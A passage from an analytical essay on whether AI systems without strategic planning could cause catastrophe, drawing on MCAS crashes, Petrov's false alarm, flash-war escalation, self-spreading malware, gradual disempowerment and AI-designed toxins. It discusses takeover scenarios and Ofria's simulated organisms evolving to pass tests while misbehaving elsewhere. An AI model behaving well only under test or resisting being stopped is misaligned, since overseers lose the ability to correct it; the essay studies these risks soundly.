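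Boeing had evidence that pilots could take too long to respond. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA about it.

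The formula needs a change for cases like this because it assumes that damage builds up steadily. An aircraft may suffer no damage for several minutes and then hit the ground. The outcome depends on whether people can notice the problem, decide to act and halt the system before recovery becomes impossible. Halting it even one second too late would kill everyone on board.

Boeing could have reduced the danger by giving MCAS less power. It had already used a version on a military refuelling aircraft that relied on at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing's first design for the 737 MAX allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, but in 2016 the company raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at lower speeds. The comparison supports the premise in one respect, because limiting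 what a reflex system can do limits its harm, but it also shows how easily designers can relax the limit later.

Correction was slow outside the cockpit too. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX during the 132 days between the two crashes. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix might take about six weeks. The second crash came 15 weeks later, before any fix was ready. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's staff that the reliance on one sensor had not raised serious red flags for him after the first crash, because the cockpit design assumed that pilots would intervene. The first crash had already shown that pilots might not be able to intervene successfully.

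### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty near Moscow, judged that this was a false alarm and didn't pass it on as an attack. The warning had come from a rare technical fault.

Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but he had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might also have doubted the warning. We can't know how likely they were to order a launch.

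It is easier to say what an automatic response would have done, because this depends on its rule. If the Soviet Union had connected its missiles to the warning system with the rule "if the satellites detect an attack, launch", the false alarm would have started a nuclear war. A rule that also required ground radar to detect the missiles would probably have prevented a launch, since there were no missiles to detect. But radar detects missiles later than satellites do, so waiting for it would leave less time to respond to a real attack. An engineer who worried most about a surprise attack might therefore have chosen the more dangerous rule.

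Petrov later said he doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more. He was thinking about what the other side would be trying to achieve. A reflex system can't do this unless somebody foresees the situation and writes a rule for it, such as a minimum number of missiles. It might also learn such a rule from examples, but there have been no nuclear attacks between superpowers to learn from.

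The formula assumes that the damage has already begun, so the longer people take to decide, the greater the harm. Before an irreversible action, delay gives people a chance to find the mistake. Knight would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars if software had automatically stopped its trading program, but launching missiles automatically could have started a war over a faulty warning.

### What applies to machine learning

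One objection is that these cases might be irrelevant to modern AI because none of the systems learned anything. Engineers wrote the rules, and in each case the rule or the equipment it relied on had a fault that careful people could have found.

The formula applies equally to a learned policy. A neural network that trades shares can lose money as quickly as a written program, and a pilot has the same few seconds to correct a network that controls an aircraft's tail. In both cases people have delegated authority to a system that acts before they can check its decisions. Machine learning may also lead people to delegate more, since it can handle tasks that nobody could write adequate rules for, such as recognising a vehicle in a camera image.

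Identical copies of a system also add to the risk because they share the same faults. Every 737 MAX carried MCAS, so a bad sensor could cause the same problem on any of them. Thousands of customers may use copies of one AI model, and an unusual event could lead all the copies to make the same mistake at once. The Flash Crash shows that systems from different firms can also fail together if they respond to the same signals in similar ways. But when software is shared, an engineer who finds the fault can correct every copy.

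Finding the fault is likely to be harder with a learned system. Investigators traced Knight's loss to a counter that somebody had moved seven years earlier, but a neural network may have no comparable line of code to find. Retraining it may remove the mistake in the cases people test and leave it in others. A learned system might, though, cope with some situations that its designers failed to anticipate. We can't tell from these accidents whether a learned system would fail more or less often than a hand-written one, since people remember them only because something went wrong, and we would also need to know how often similar systems worked well.

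### Weapons that choose their own targets

An *autonomous weapon* can select and attack a target without a person approving that attack, and it doesn't have to plan to do so. A weapon that fires at anything matching a certain radar signal can be a reflex system, while one that works out a route to its target may be a local planner. An early use may have been in Libya in March 2020, though it isn't certain that the drones were choosing their own targets.

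Armed forces have a strong reason to automate, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The same pressure exists in cyberwarfare. In 2014 a leak revealed MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program to detect and block cyberattacks. The program would also have been able to strike back without a human decision.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warn that accidents in automated warfare could get out of control before people can intervene. In their scenario, rival armed forces, each afraid that the other will react faster, gradually hand decisions about retaliation to AI systems. One system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's system responds to this real attack, and the exchange escalates before anybody understands how it began. They call this a "flash war", by analogy with the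 Flash Crash.

Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose the first mistaken strike has a size of 1 and each reply is k times as large as the strike before it. After n replies the total is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ

If each side replies with half the force it received, the total force never reaches twice that of the original mistake, however fast the systems are. If each side replies with equal force, ten replies bring the total to 11 times the original. If each reply is twice as large as the last, ten replies bring it to 2,047 times. If replies come once a minute and leaders need ten minutes to intervene, the war will have reached that size by then. Real armed forces would run out of weapons or targets, and real replies don't follow a fixed ratio. Even so, a rule limiting the size of an automatic response could matter more than a few extra minutes.

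The comparison with the stock market also has an important weakness, because two countries at war have no authority above them that can make both pause. In 2010 all trading in the E-mini went through one exchange, which could pause everyone at once, and exchanges could cancel the worst share trades afterwards. Countries at war might each suspect that a pause would help the other, and nobody can undo the damage from an explosion. Automated escalation could therefore be much worse than a market crash, which also gives governments more reason to avoid it. There is no known case of automated systems starting a war. The scenario of Hendrycks and colleagues requires both sides to automate retaliation, and to let the automatic replies become large enough to matter, before either has a reliable way to stop.

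International rules remain weak. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for further talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. As of early October 2026 there was none, and the convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November.

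Commitments on nuclear weapons are stronger, but they are political promises without inspections. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of the actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision itself, which leaves room for AI in the systems used to detect an attack. A leader with a few minutes to decide and a warning that seems certain could formally be in control but do little more than approve what the system recommends. Petrov's presence helped because he had reason to doubt the warning and was willing to act on that doubt.

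### How much harm the cases support

People stopped the systems that caused these accidents, and often made the next accident less likely. Within five weeks of the Flash Crash, US regulators approved *circuit breakers* that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. They began with S&P 500 shares and extended the scheme in September 2010. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. None of the systems tried to prevent people from stopping or changing them, as we would expect from the correction argument.

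But people didn't always learn enough from earlier failures. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data for real trading. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A rule requiring brokers to limit such risks had already come into force, and Knight was breaking it. The crash of Lion Air flight 610 was a much clearer warning, but another 157 people died before regulators grounded the aircraft.

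The two MCAS crashes are enough to show that reflex systems can do serious harm. Each killed far more than the 50 people in California's definition of catastrophic risk, although that law concerns advanced AI models and wouldn't apply to MCAS. The financial cases are weaker evidence. Knight's loss was less than half of California's $1 billion threshold. The Flash Crash erased hundreds of billions of dollars in market value, but most of it soon returned, so the lasting damage was much smaller.

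None of the accidents comes close to a global catastrophe of 10 million deaths, and they can't show that a reflex system could cause one merely by acting quickly. But nuclear weapons can already kill that many people. If a government connected them to an automatic response, a false alarm could cause a global catastrophe even if no system involved plans or seeks power. An existential catastrophe would require more, and we can't estimate how likely it would be from a false alarm like the one in 1983.

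## Can a system without a strategy resist being stopped?

The second premise of the correction argument is that a system which doesn't seek power won't resist being stopped. But a system can be very hard to stop even if it never tries to resist. It may copy itself faster than people can delete it. Attempts to remove it may leave behind the versions they don't work on. Or people may depend on it so much that nobody wants to switch it off.

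### Copies that spread faster than people can delete them

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The same measure applies to software that copies itself between machines. If one machine is infected at the start, the average number of new infections in generation n is Rⁿ.

If R is 3, the first machine infects 3 others, those infect 9, and the tenth generation contains 59,049. If R is 0.9, the outbreak dies out. Even 1,000 infected machines would produce about 349 new infections in the tenth generation and about 9,000 in total.

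Both outbreaks could involve the same program. If the owners of 70% of machines have repaired the flaw that lets it in, seven out of ten infections fail and R falls from 3 to 0.9. To end an outbreak this way, the share of immune machines has to be greater than

1 − 1/R

which is two-thirds when R is 3 and 90% when R is 10. Deleting copies without lowering R achieves much less. Suppose a clean-up removes 99% of the 59,049 copies. About 590 remain, and if R is still 3, there will be nearly 48,000 new infections in the fourth generation after that.

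The most expensive real example is NotPetya, a program that began to spread on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as the Russian military. Inside a firm's network, the program spread between computers without further instructions, partly through a flaw in Windows and partly with passwords it found on infected machines. It scrambled their data and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back. Within hours it had reached companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, ten times California's threshold for catastrophic property damage.

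Nobody could switch NotPetya off centrally. Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw three months earlier, but the stolen passwords let the program into patched machines too. Researchers found that a file with a certain name would stop it from running, but somebody had to put the file on each computer in advance. The outbreak faded largely because the program spread inside the networks it had already reached and eventually ran out of computers to infect. Maersk then had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

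WannaCry, a similar program, had spread around the world a month earlier. Its code checked a web address before doing any damage, and its spread slowed dramatically when a researcher registered that address. One person could disable most copies at once because they kept checking the address. A strategic system that understood what the address was for would have had a reason to stop checking it.

Carlsmith compares power-seeking AI to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads, and he accepts that this analogy is closer than nuclear contamination. He says a building that stores a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should be able to survive a nuclear attack. The analogy is weaker after people respond, because an AI that plans, unlike a virus, could look for a new way in when they closed the old one. But even a problem that involves no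 planning can grow beyond people's ability to contain it.

Biological viruses have already caused harm on a global scale. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic use as a threshold for a global catastrophe. People noticed the virus within weeks and made enormous efforts to contain it, yet it spread to almost every country.

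The comparison with software has limits. A computer virus can kill people only if it disables or controls something their lives depend on, and people can restore a computer from a backup. COVID-19 also did not come close to ending civilisation. So copying is a good reason not to let the second premise reassure us about serious harm, but a much weaker reason to expect an existential catastrophe.

### What removal leaves behind

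Doctors who treat an infection with antibiotics can make the next infection harder to treat. Suppose that 10 bacteria in a million have a mutation that protects them from a drug. Each course of treatment kills 99% of the ordinary bacteria but only 10% of the protected ones, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. Each course therefore multiplies the ratio of protected to ordinary bacteria by

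0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90

| Courses of treatment | Share of bacteria with protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 88% |

No bacterium has learned anything about the drug. Each of the first three courses kills more than 90% of the bacteria and so seems to work well, but a fourth would kill only about 21%.

Selection can even produce behaviour that looks like deceiving an examiner. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms multiplied as they copied themselves and mutated. After each mutation, Ofria paused the simulation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, so they passed the test and went on multiplying outside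 it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed by chance.

A strategic system might behave well in a test because it predicts what the testers will do. Ofria's organisms predicted nothing, but his test still stopped measuring what he cared about. For removal to have the same effect on AI systems, four things would have to be true:

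- The systems differ in ways that affect whether people detect or remove them.
- New systems inherit these differences from the ones that survive.
- Some systems survive each attempt at removal.
- The cycle repeats often enough for rare variants to become common.

Ordinary computer viruses mostly don't meet the first condition, because their copies are nearly exact and new versions usually come from human programmers. A self-copying program that used a language model to rewrite its code could meet it. AI development may already come closer. If a company tests many versions of a model, discards those that misbehave and builds the next generation from the rest, it may keep versions that behave well only during tests. Developers can vary their tests and examine a model's internal workings, though Ofria's second attempt shows that changing a test may not be enough.

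Selection is also limited because it can only favour variants that already exist, and only if some of them survive. If people delete every copy at the first attempt, nothing is left to adapt, whereas a planner could prepare for that attempt before it happened.

### Systems that people keep

An AI model can stay in service without a plan of its own if its users argue for it. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

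Competition can keep a system running even if all its users would be better off if they all stopped using it. Suppose 100 firms use a system that earns each of them 5. Each firm's use also causes harm of 10, spread equally over all 100, so every firm loses 0.1 for each firm that uses the system.

| What the firms do | Result for one firm |
|---|---|
| All 100 use the system | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| This firm stops and the other 99 continue | 0 − 9.9 = −9.9 |
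| All 100 stop | 0 |

A firm that stops alone gives up 5 to avoid 0.1 of harm, so every firm continues. The firms need an agreement or a law to reach the best result. The example holds whether or not the system plans.

### The newsfeed and the toaster

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a much larger failure in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He feared that automated systems pursuing easily measured goals would gradually replace human reasoning as the main influence on society's direction. Police forces, for instance, might become better at creating a false sense of security than at making people safe.

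About two years later, Richard Ngo read this as a warning about narrow systems without agency, and he was sceptical. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people usually stop uses that are clearly bad for humanity. He expected a slow catastrophe to attract unprecedented support for stopping it. He also thought that some of the examples needed more than a narrow system. To keep surveys from revealing police failures, an AI might have to plan how to suppress the surveys and overcome people's objections, which sounded to him like a misaligned agent.

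Christiano replied that the systems he had in mind understood what they were doing. People were the ones relying on trial and error, he said, because they had to choose systems by their results without understanding how the systems worked. He hadn't meant to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, or agents from non-agents.

Ngo then gave Facebook's newsfeed as an example of a system that weakly steers the future towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano answered that it steers the world no more meaningfully than a toaster steers it towards more toast. He argued that polarisation is an accidental by-product of the feed's short-term choices, so better technology wouldn't necessarily produce more of it. He thought *A/B testing*, in which a company tries two versions of a product on different users and keeps the one that scores better, was much closer to steering.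 If companies ran such tests on more people over longer periods, the tests would select for whatever raised the score in the long run.

Ngo later added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misread Christiano and no longer fully endorsed that section. Christiano's essay is therefore poor support for the claim that non-agentic systems could cause a slow catastrophe. Anyone who makes that claim still needs to answer Ngo's arguments against it.

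They also discussed why people couldn't keep replacing bad systems with better ones. Christiano thought people might keep failing to solve the problem while change accelerated, until they could no longer replace the systems. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people might eventually be unable to reverse the changes because they would have no alternative to the AI systems and because the systems could stop them. The first reason, dependence, could apply to a reflex system, while the second is much closer to the power-seeking that Carlsmith describes.

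### What happens when researchers change the feed

Several field experiments have tested how much a feed's ranking affects people's politics. Andrew Guess and Brendan Nyhan, each with colleagues, published results from Facebook and Instagram in 2023. Studies of X (formerly Twitter) followed, by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues in *Science* in 2025 and by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026.

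| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Newest posts first, for three months | No detectable effect on polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | About a third less content from like-minded sources, for three months | No measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes |
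| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | More or less hostile political content, over ten days | Feelings towards the other party changed by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 5,000 on X | Ranked feed or newest posts first, for seven weeks | Turning ranking on moved some opinions to the right |

Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's social media feeds without the platform's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other political party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The researchers compared the size of the change to about three years of the normal trend in the United States. They didn't show that the change would last, or that a longer experiment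 would produce a proportionally larger change.

Turning off a reflex system may leave much of its influence in place, even though the system does not resist. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users who switched from a newest-first feed to the ranked one became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

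The Facebook results don't rule out larger effects. They cover three months around one election, when Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024. An experiment that changes some people's feeds also can't measure how ranking affects everybody at once, for instance by changing what politicians and newspapers choose to publish. Still, the measured effects are far too small to suggest that feeds alone are leading society to catastrophe. Guess and colleagues also found that people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram without the usual ranking, which gives Meta a strong reason to keep it, since the company sells advertising.

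### Production that nobody directs

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

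His main story concerns a "production web". Companies adopt software that can manage staff, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they do any harm. Countries with strict rules either relax them or lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

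Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, but competition leads to the same result. He concludes that fixing or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not be enough, because another could take over its role. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Christiano objected that the story seems to require ordinary misalignment. He asked why an automated company that really served its shareholders would keep producing things while they ran out of oxygen. An aligned chief executive could explain the problem to the board and help to negotiate a way out. He also thought that companies could look after people while losing very little efficiency.

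Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive, then stop because competitors move faster without such meetings. Every board might wish the others would slow down, as in the example of the 100 firms. This explains how control could weaken, but Christiano's question about the later stages is harder to answer, because owners about to suffocate have an overwhelming reason to accept lower profits. One commenter on Critch's post also objected that real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against them.

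### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of why people might lose control without any AI system seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Consumers can buy coffee because they are paid for useful work, and a government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

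If AI replaced most human work, this need would disappear. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Strikes would lose their force, and consumers would have less money to influence what companies make. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, and so become more dependent on it.

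Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can put these resources to more profitable use. Harmful institutions in the past still depended on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. An automated economy might keep running without meeting those needs.

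The best objection is that people would still have political power while this was happening. Ngo argued before the paper appeared that poorer citizens could vote for redistribution, and that AI should make the world much richer, leaving more to share. People could also ask capable AI advisers how to keep their influence, but controls on such an adviser might forbid it to recommend anything that could destabilise the government. Kulveit and colleagues would answer the point about votes by saying that economic power can undermine political power. The outcome probably depends on how early people act, since they have the most leverage before AI has replaced most of their work.

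### A society that gets easier to break

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is small but the total can be very harmful.

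Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and people with little expertise use AI to develop pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. People who no longer trust official information, for example, may ignore warnings during an epidemic.

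Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and how they interpret a danger changes what happens. His example is a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail is enough to make it fail. Expectations about AI could similarly provoke political movements long before the predicted harm arrives.

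This is a strong objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which depends on damage accumulating faster than people repair it. Suppose society's resilience starts at 100 and each disruption lowers it by 5. If people restore 4 before the next disruption, resilience falls to 50 after 50 rounds of damage and repair. If they restore all 5, it returns to 100 each time. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downward. Her scenario also needs a separate reason why survivors could not rebuild.

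The objection is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss why people might fail to organise. Jedlička expects that opposition could lead to major social conflict, which might itself be dangerous, and he doesn't claim that opposition would make the transition safe.

### Where the strategy comes back in

We can test whether these stories are about reflex systems by replacing every AI system in them with one that never compares consequences. The newsfeed example would hardly change, but Critch's story would change a great deal, because his management software can plan from the start. In a faster version of his story, automated organisations publish selected news to win public support and send armed drones to put pressure on heads of state. A system following a fixed rule is unlikely to do that against governments that are trying to stop it.

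In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people, such as criminals and governments, do much of the planning. She says her argument also holds for narrower AI with extreme capabilities in particular domains, but such AI might still plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise treats gradual loss of control as the unintentional result of many agents' actions, but leaves open how competent the systems are.

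*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI takes over so much paid work that people can't afford to live, and in which most of the remedies come after the systems are in use.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all human cognitive work, including deciding where to invest and whom to hire. Systems that good at running companies would probably be strategic, since they would have to predict how competitors, customers and regulators would respond. But none of them would have to seek power for itself. People would hand over power because it was profitable or convenient. If this is possible, it directly challenges the correction argument that systems that don't seek power are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't show that reflex systems could cause one.

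Companies can also supply the strategy that a reflex system lacks. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and some doctors warned from the beginning that it was poisonous. Its makers defended it for decades, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. A company that profits from a harmful algorithm can lobby against a ban in the same way. Carlsmith counts companies as human agents because people are a central part of them. By that standard, the resistance comes from people, though it would come from AI if the company were automated and AI made these decisions.

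## Narrow systems directed by people with a plan

The makers of leaded petrol wanted to sell fuel and tolerated the poisoning. Somebody who uses an AI system as a weapon wants the damage itself, and so has a stronger reason to hide it and keep it going. The third premise of the correction argument, that people will correct the harm before it becomes existential, might therefore fail even for a system that has no strategy and won't hide what it is doing, because its user might hide it.

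### Separating the strategy from the machine

In Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI system's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that people are in the way and contain useful material, so it takes control and humanity dies. To do this, the system needs all three properties that worry Carlsmith: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

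A modified version of the story removes the last two from the machine. The system is still extremely good at technical work, but it can't plan strategically. Its owner can, and uses it to gain power. The owner:

- breaks the plan into steps that the system can carry out
- decides what to do whenever a step calls for strategic judgement
- hides the system from anybody who might interfere
- uses it on a larger scale as the plan succeeds

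If this works, everybody except the owner permanently loses control of the future, much as in the original story. The example is meant to show that capability, planning and strategic awareness need only exist somewhere in the combination of people and machines. An intelligence agency would be a more realistic owner. Its system might be very good at breaking into foreign networks, while its officers decide when to act, when to wait and what to do if the other side notices.

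The story challenges the idea that a system with no strategy of its own is unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe. It is consistent with Carlsmith's six premises, which concern AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

The argument depends on the claim that machines can have very powerful abilities without planning. This is plausible for predicting the shape of a protein, but less plausible for running a long cyber operation or winning over a hostile official, because doing either well involves anticipating how people will respond. The argument is also that human-directed systems are the more urgent danger, because great capability may arrive well before machines can plan strategically. That looked more likely before developers began selling their strongest models as agents. The systems that have exceptional skill but do no planning are now mainly specialised tools.

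### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant for enriching uranium. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

The worm followed fixed rules. On most of the computers it reached, it did little except copy itself. When it found the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges, it made the machines spin at damaging speeds and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. The people who wrote the worm had thought about what the operators would do if they saw the true readings, and had written the deception into the code. The worm itself had no representation of the operators or how they would react.

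Iran's engineers could see that centrifuges were failing but had trouble finding out why. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Its false readings increased the time to notice in the earlier formula for damage. A strategic system might have planned this deception itself, but here the attackers planned it. They also adapted Stuxnet by releasing new versions in 2009 and 2010.

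But correction eventually worked. The worm spread to computers around the world, which helped to expose it. Researchers then published how it operated, software companies closed the holes it had used, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Stuxnet shows that people can conceal a reflex system well enough to delay correction, but not that they can delay it indefinitely.

### Is the combined system strategic after all?

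One reply to the modified paperclip story is that the owner and the machine form a single strategic system. Together they have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the story moves the strategy from the machine to its owner but doesn't remove it.

This is true, but it makes the original claim much less useful. People want to know whether a machine without a strategy is safe to build or release. If its user counts as part of the system, any powerful tool becomes part of a strategic system when an ambitious person uses it. An assessor who found no planning inside the machine would then have learned little about whether it could contribute to a catastrophe.

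Whether the strategy comes from people or from the AI system still matters, because the remedies differ. Police can arrest people, and suppliers can refuse to serve them, but giving an AI system safe goals is a technical problem that nobody has fully solved. A group of people also has to communicate, buy things and trust its members, which gives investigators more evidence than they might find in a machine's internal calculations.

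Even when people notice the harm from an attack immediately, investigators can fail to identify the cause in time to prevent another. In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Nine months later, as police prepared to raid its buildings, the cult attacked the Tokyo underground and killed 14 more. The cult used no AI in either attack.

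### Is this just dual-use technology?

Nuclear physics, microbiology and computer security all have peaceful and harmful uses, so the danger from human-directed AI may be familiar. Defenders of the modified story say that advanced AI differs from earlier *dual-use* technologies because it works in many fields, costs almost nothing to copy, and can keep improving through learning. A narrow tool, by definition, does not work in many fields. Chemistry and biology are good places to check how much the other two differences matter.

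King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a demonstration by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland had asked the company to speak about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery, which its researchers had never considered. The researchers took a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it seek them instead. Within hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

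The program didn't need to understand what a weapon was. The people using it chose whether to use its toxicity predictions to avoid toxic molecules or to find them. In this case they wanted to warn their colleagues, and nobody made any of the molecules. They recommended that developers offer such models through a controlled online service and that researchers have a hotline for reporting misuse.

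Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in a reply, *A different shade of grey*, that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker who can't produce a known agent gains little from a list of 40,000 others, so the length of the list is a poor measure of the danger. New designs would matter more if they were easier to make or harder to detect, but we can't tell from the number alone whether any were.

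Biology is harder to dismiss in this way because a pathogen can spread from person to person. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, define *biological tools* as narrow but highly capable AI trained on biological data. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, summarises a US National Academies assessment, which found that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably be local. The tools had limited ability to modify pathogens in ways that could cause an epidemic, and none could design a completely new virus.

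That last finding may already be out of date. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not humans, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a significantly modified virus, so whether it contradicts the National Academies' finding depends on how different a virus must be to count as completely new.

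### Tools that anybody can copy

Few biological AI tools have safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* examined 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in 3.2%. That figure includes leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models did.

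These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because many biological models probably couldn't help anyone cause serious harm and may not need safeguards. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract most of its data. Its staff checked every model they reported as having safeguards, but they could have missed others that have them.

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, an earlier assessment of 57 leading biological tools put 13 in its category of highest concern and said that another 15 needed individual follow-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source, which matches eight of the 13.

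This weakens the third premise. A company can close the account of a customer it catches misusing its online service, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI warns that users can retrain an open model to restore abilities its developers deliberately left out. The developer no longer controls all the copies, even though the model does nothing to resist correction.

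The dual-use objection is therefore mostly right about narrow tools. They are harder to control than a nuclear reactor because people can copy them cheaply, but the same is true of computer viruses and published research. A familiar problem can still be a large one, however, since nuclear weapons and pathogens are also dual-use dangers and either could kill more than 10 million people.

### From a design to a weapon

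To turn a design on a computer into a weapon, somebody has to obtain materials and equipment, make the substance or organism, test it, produce enough of it and release it, all without being caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, and that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex laboratory procedures as major obstacles for novices. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* likewise argues that people using AI tools still need access to the biology supply chain.

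A simple calculation shows why the effect of a design tool depends on the other steps. Suppose an attack requires a good design and four further steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(design) × 0.5⁴ = P(design) × 0.0625

| Chance of a good design without AI | Chance the attack succeeds without AI | Chance with a perfect design tool | Increase |
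|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 6.25% | 2 times |
| 1% | 0.0625% | 6.25% | 100 times |

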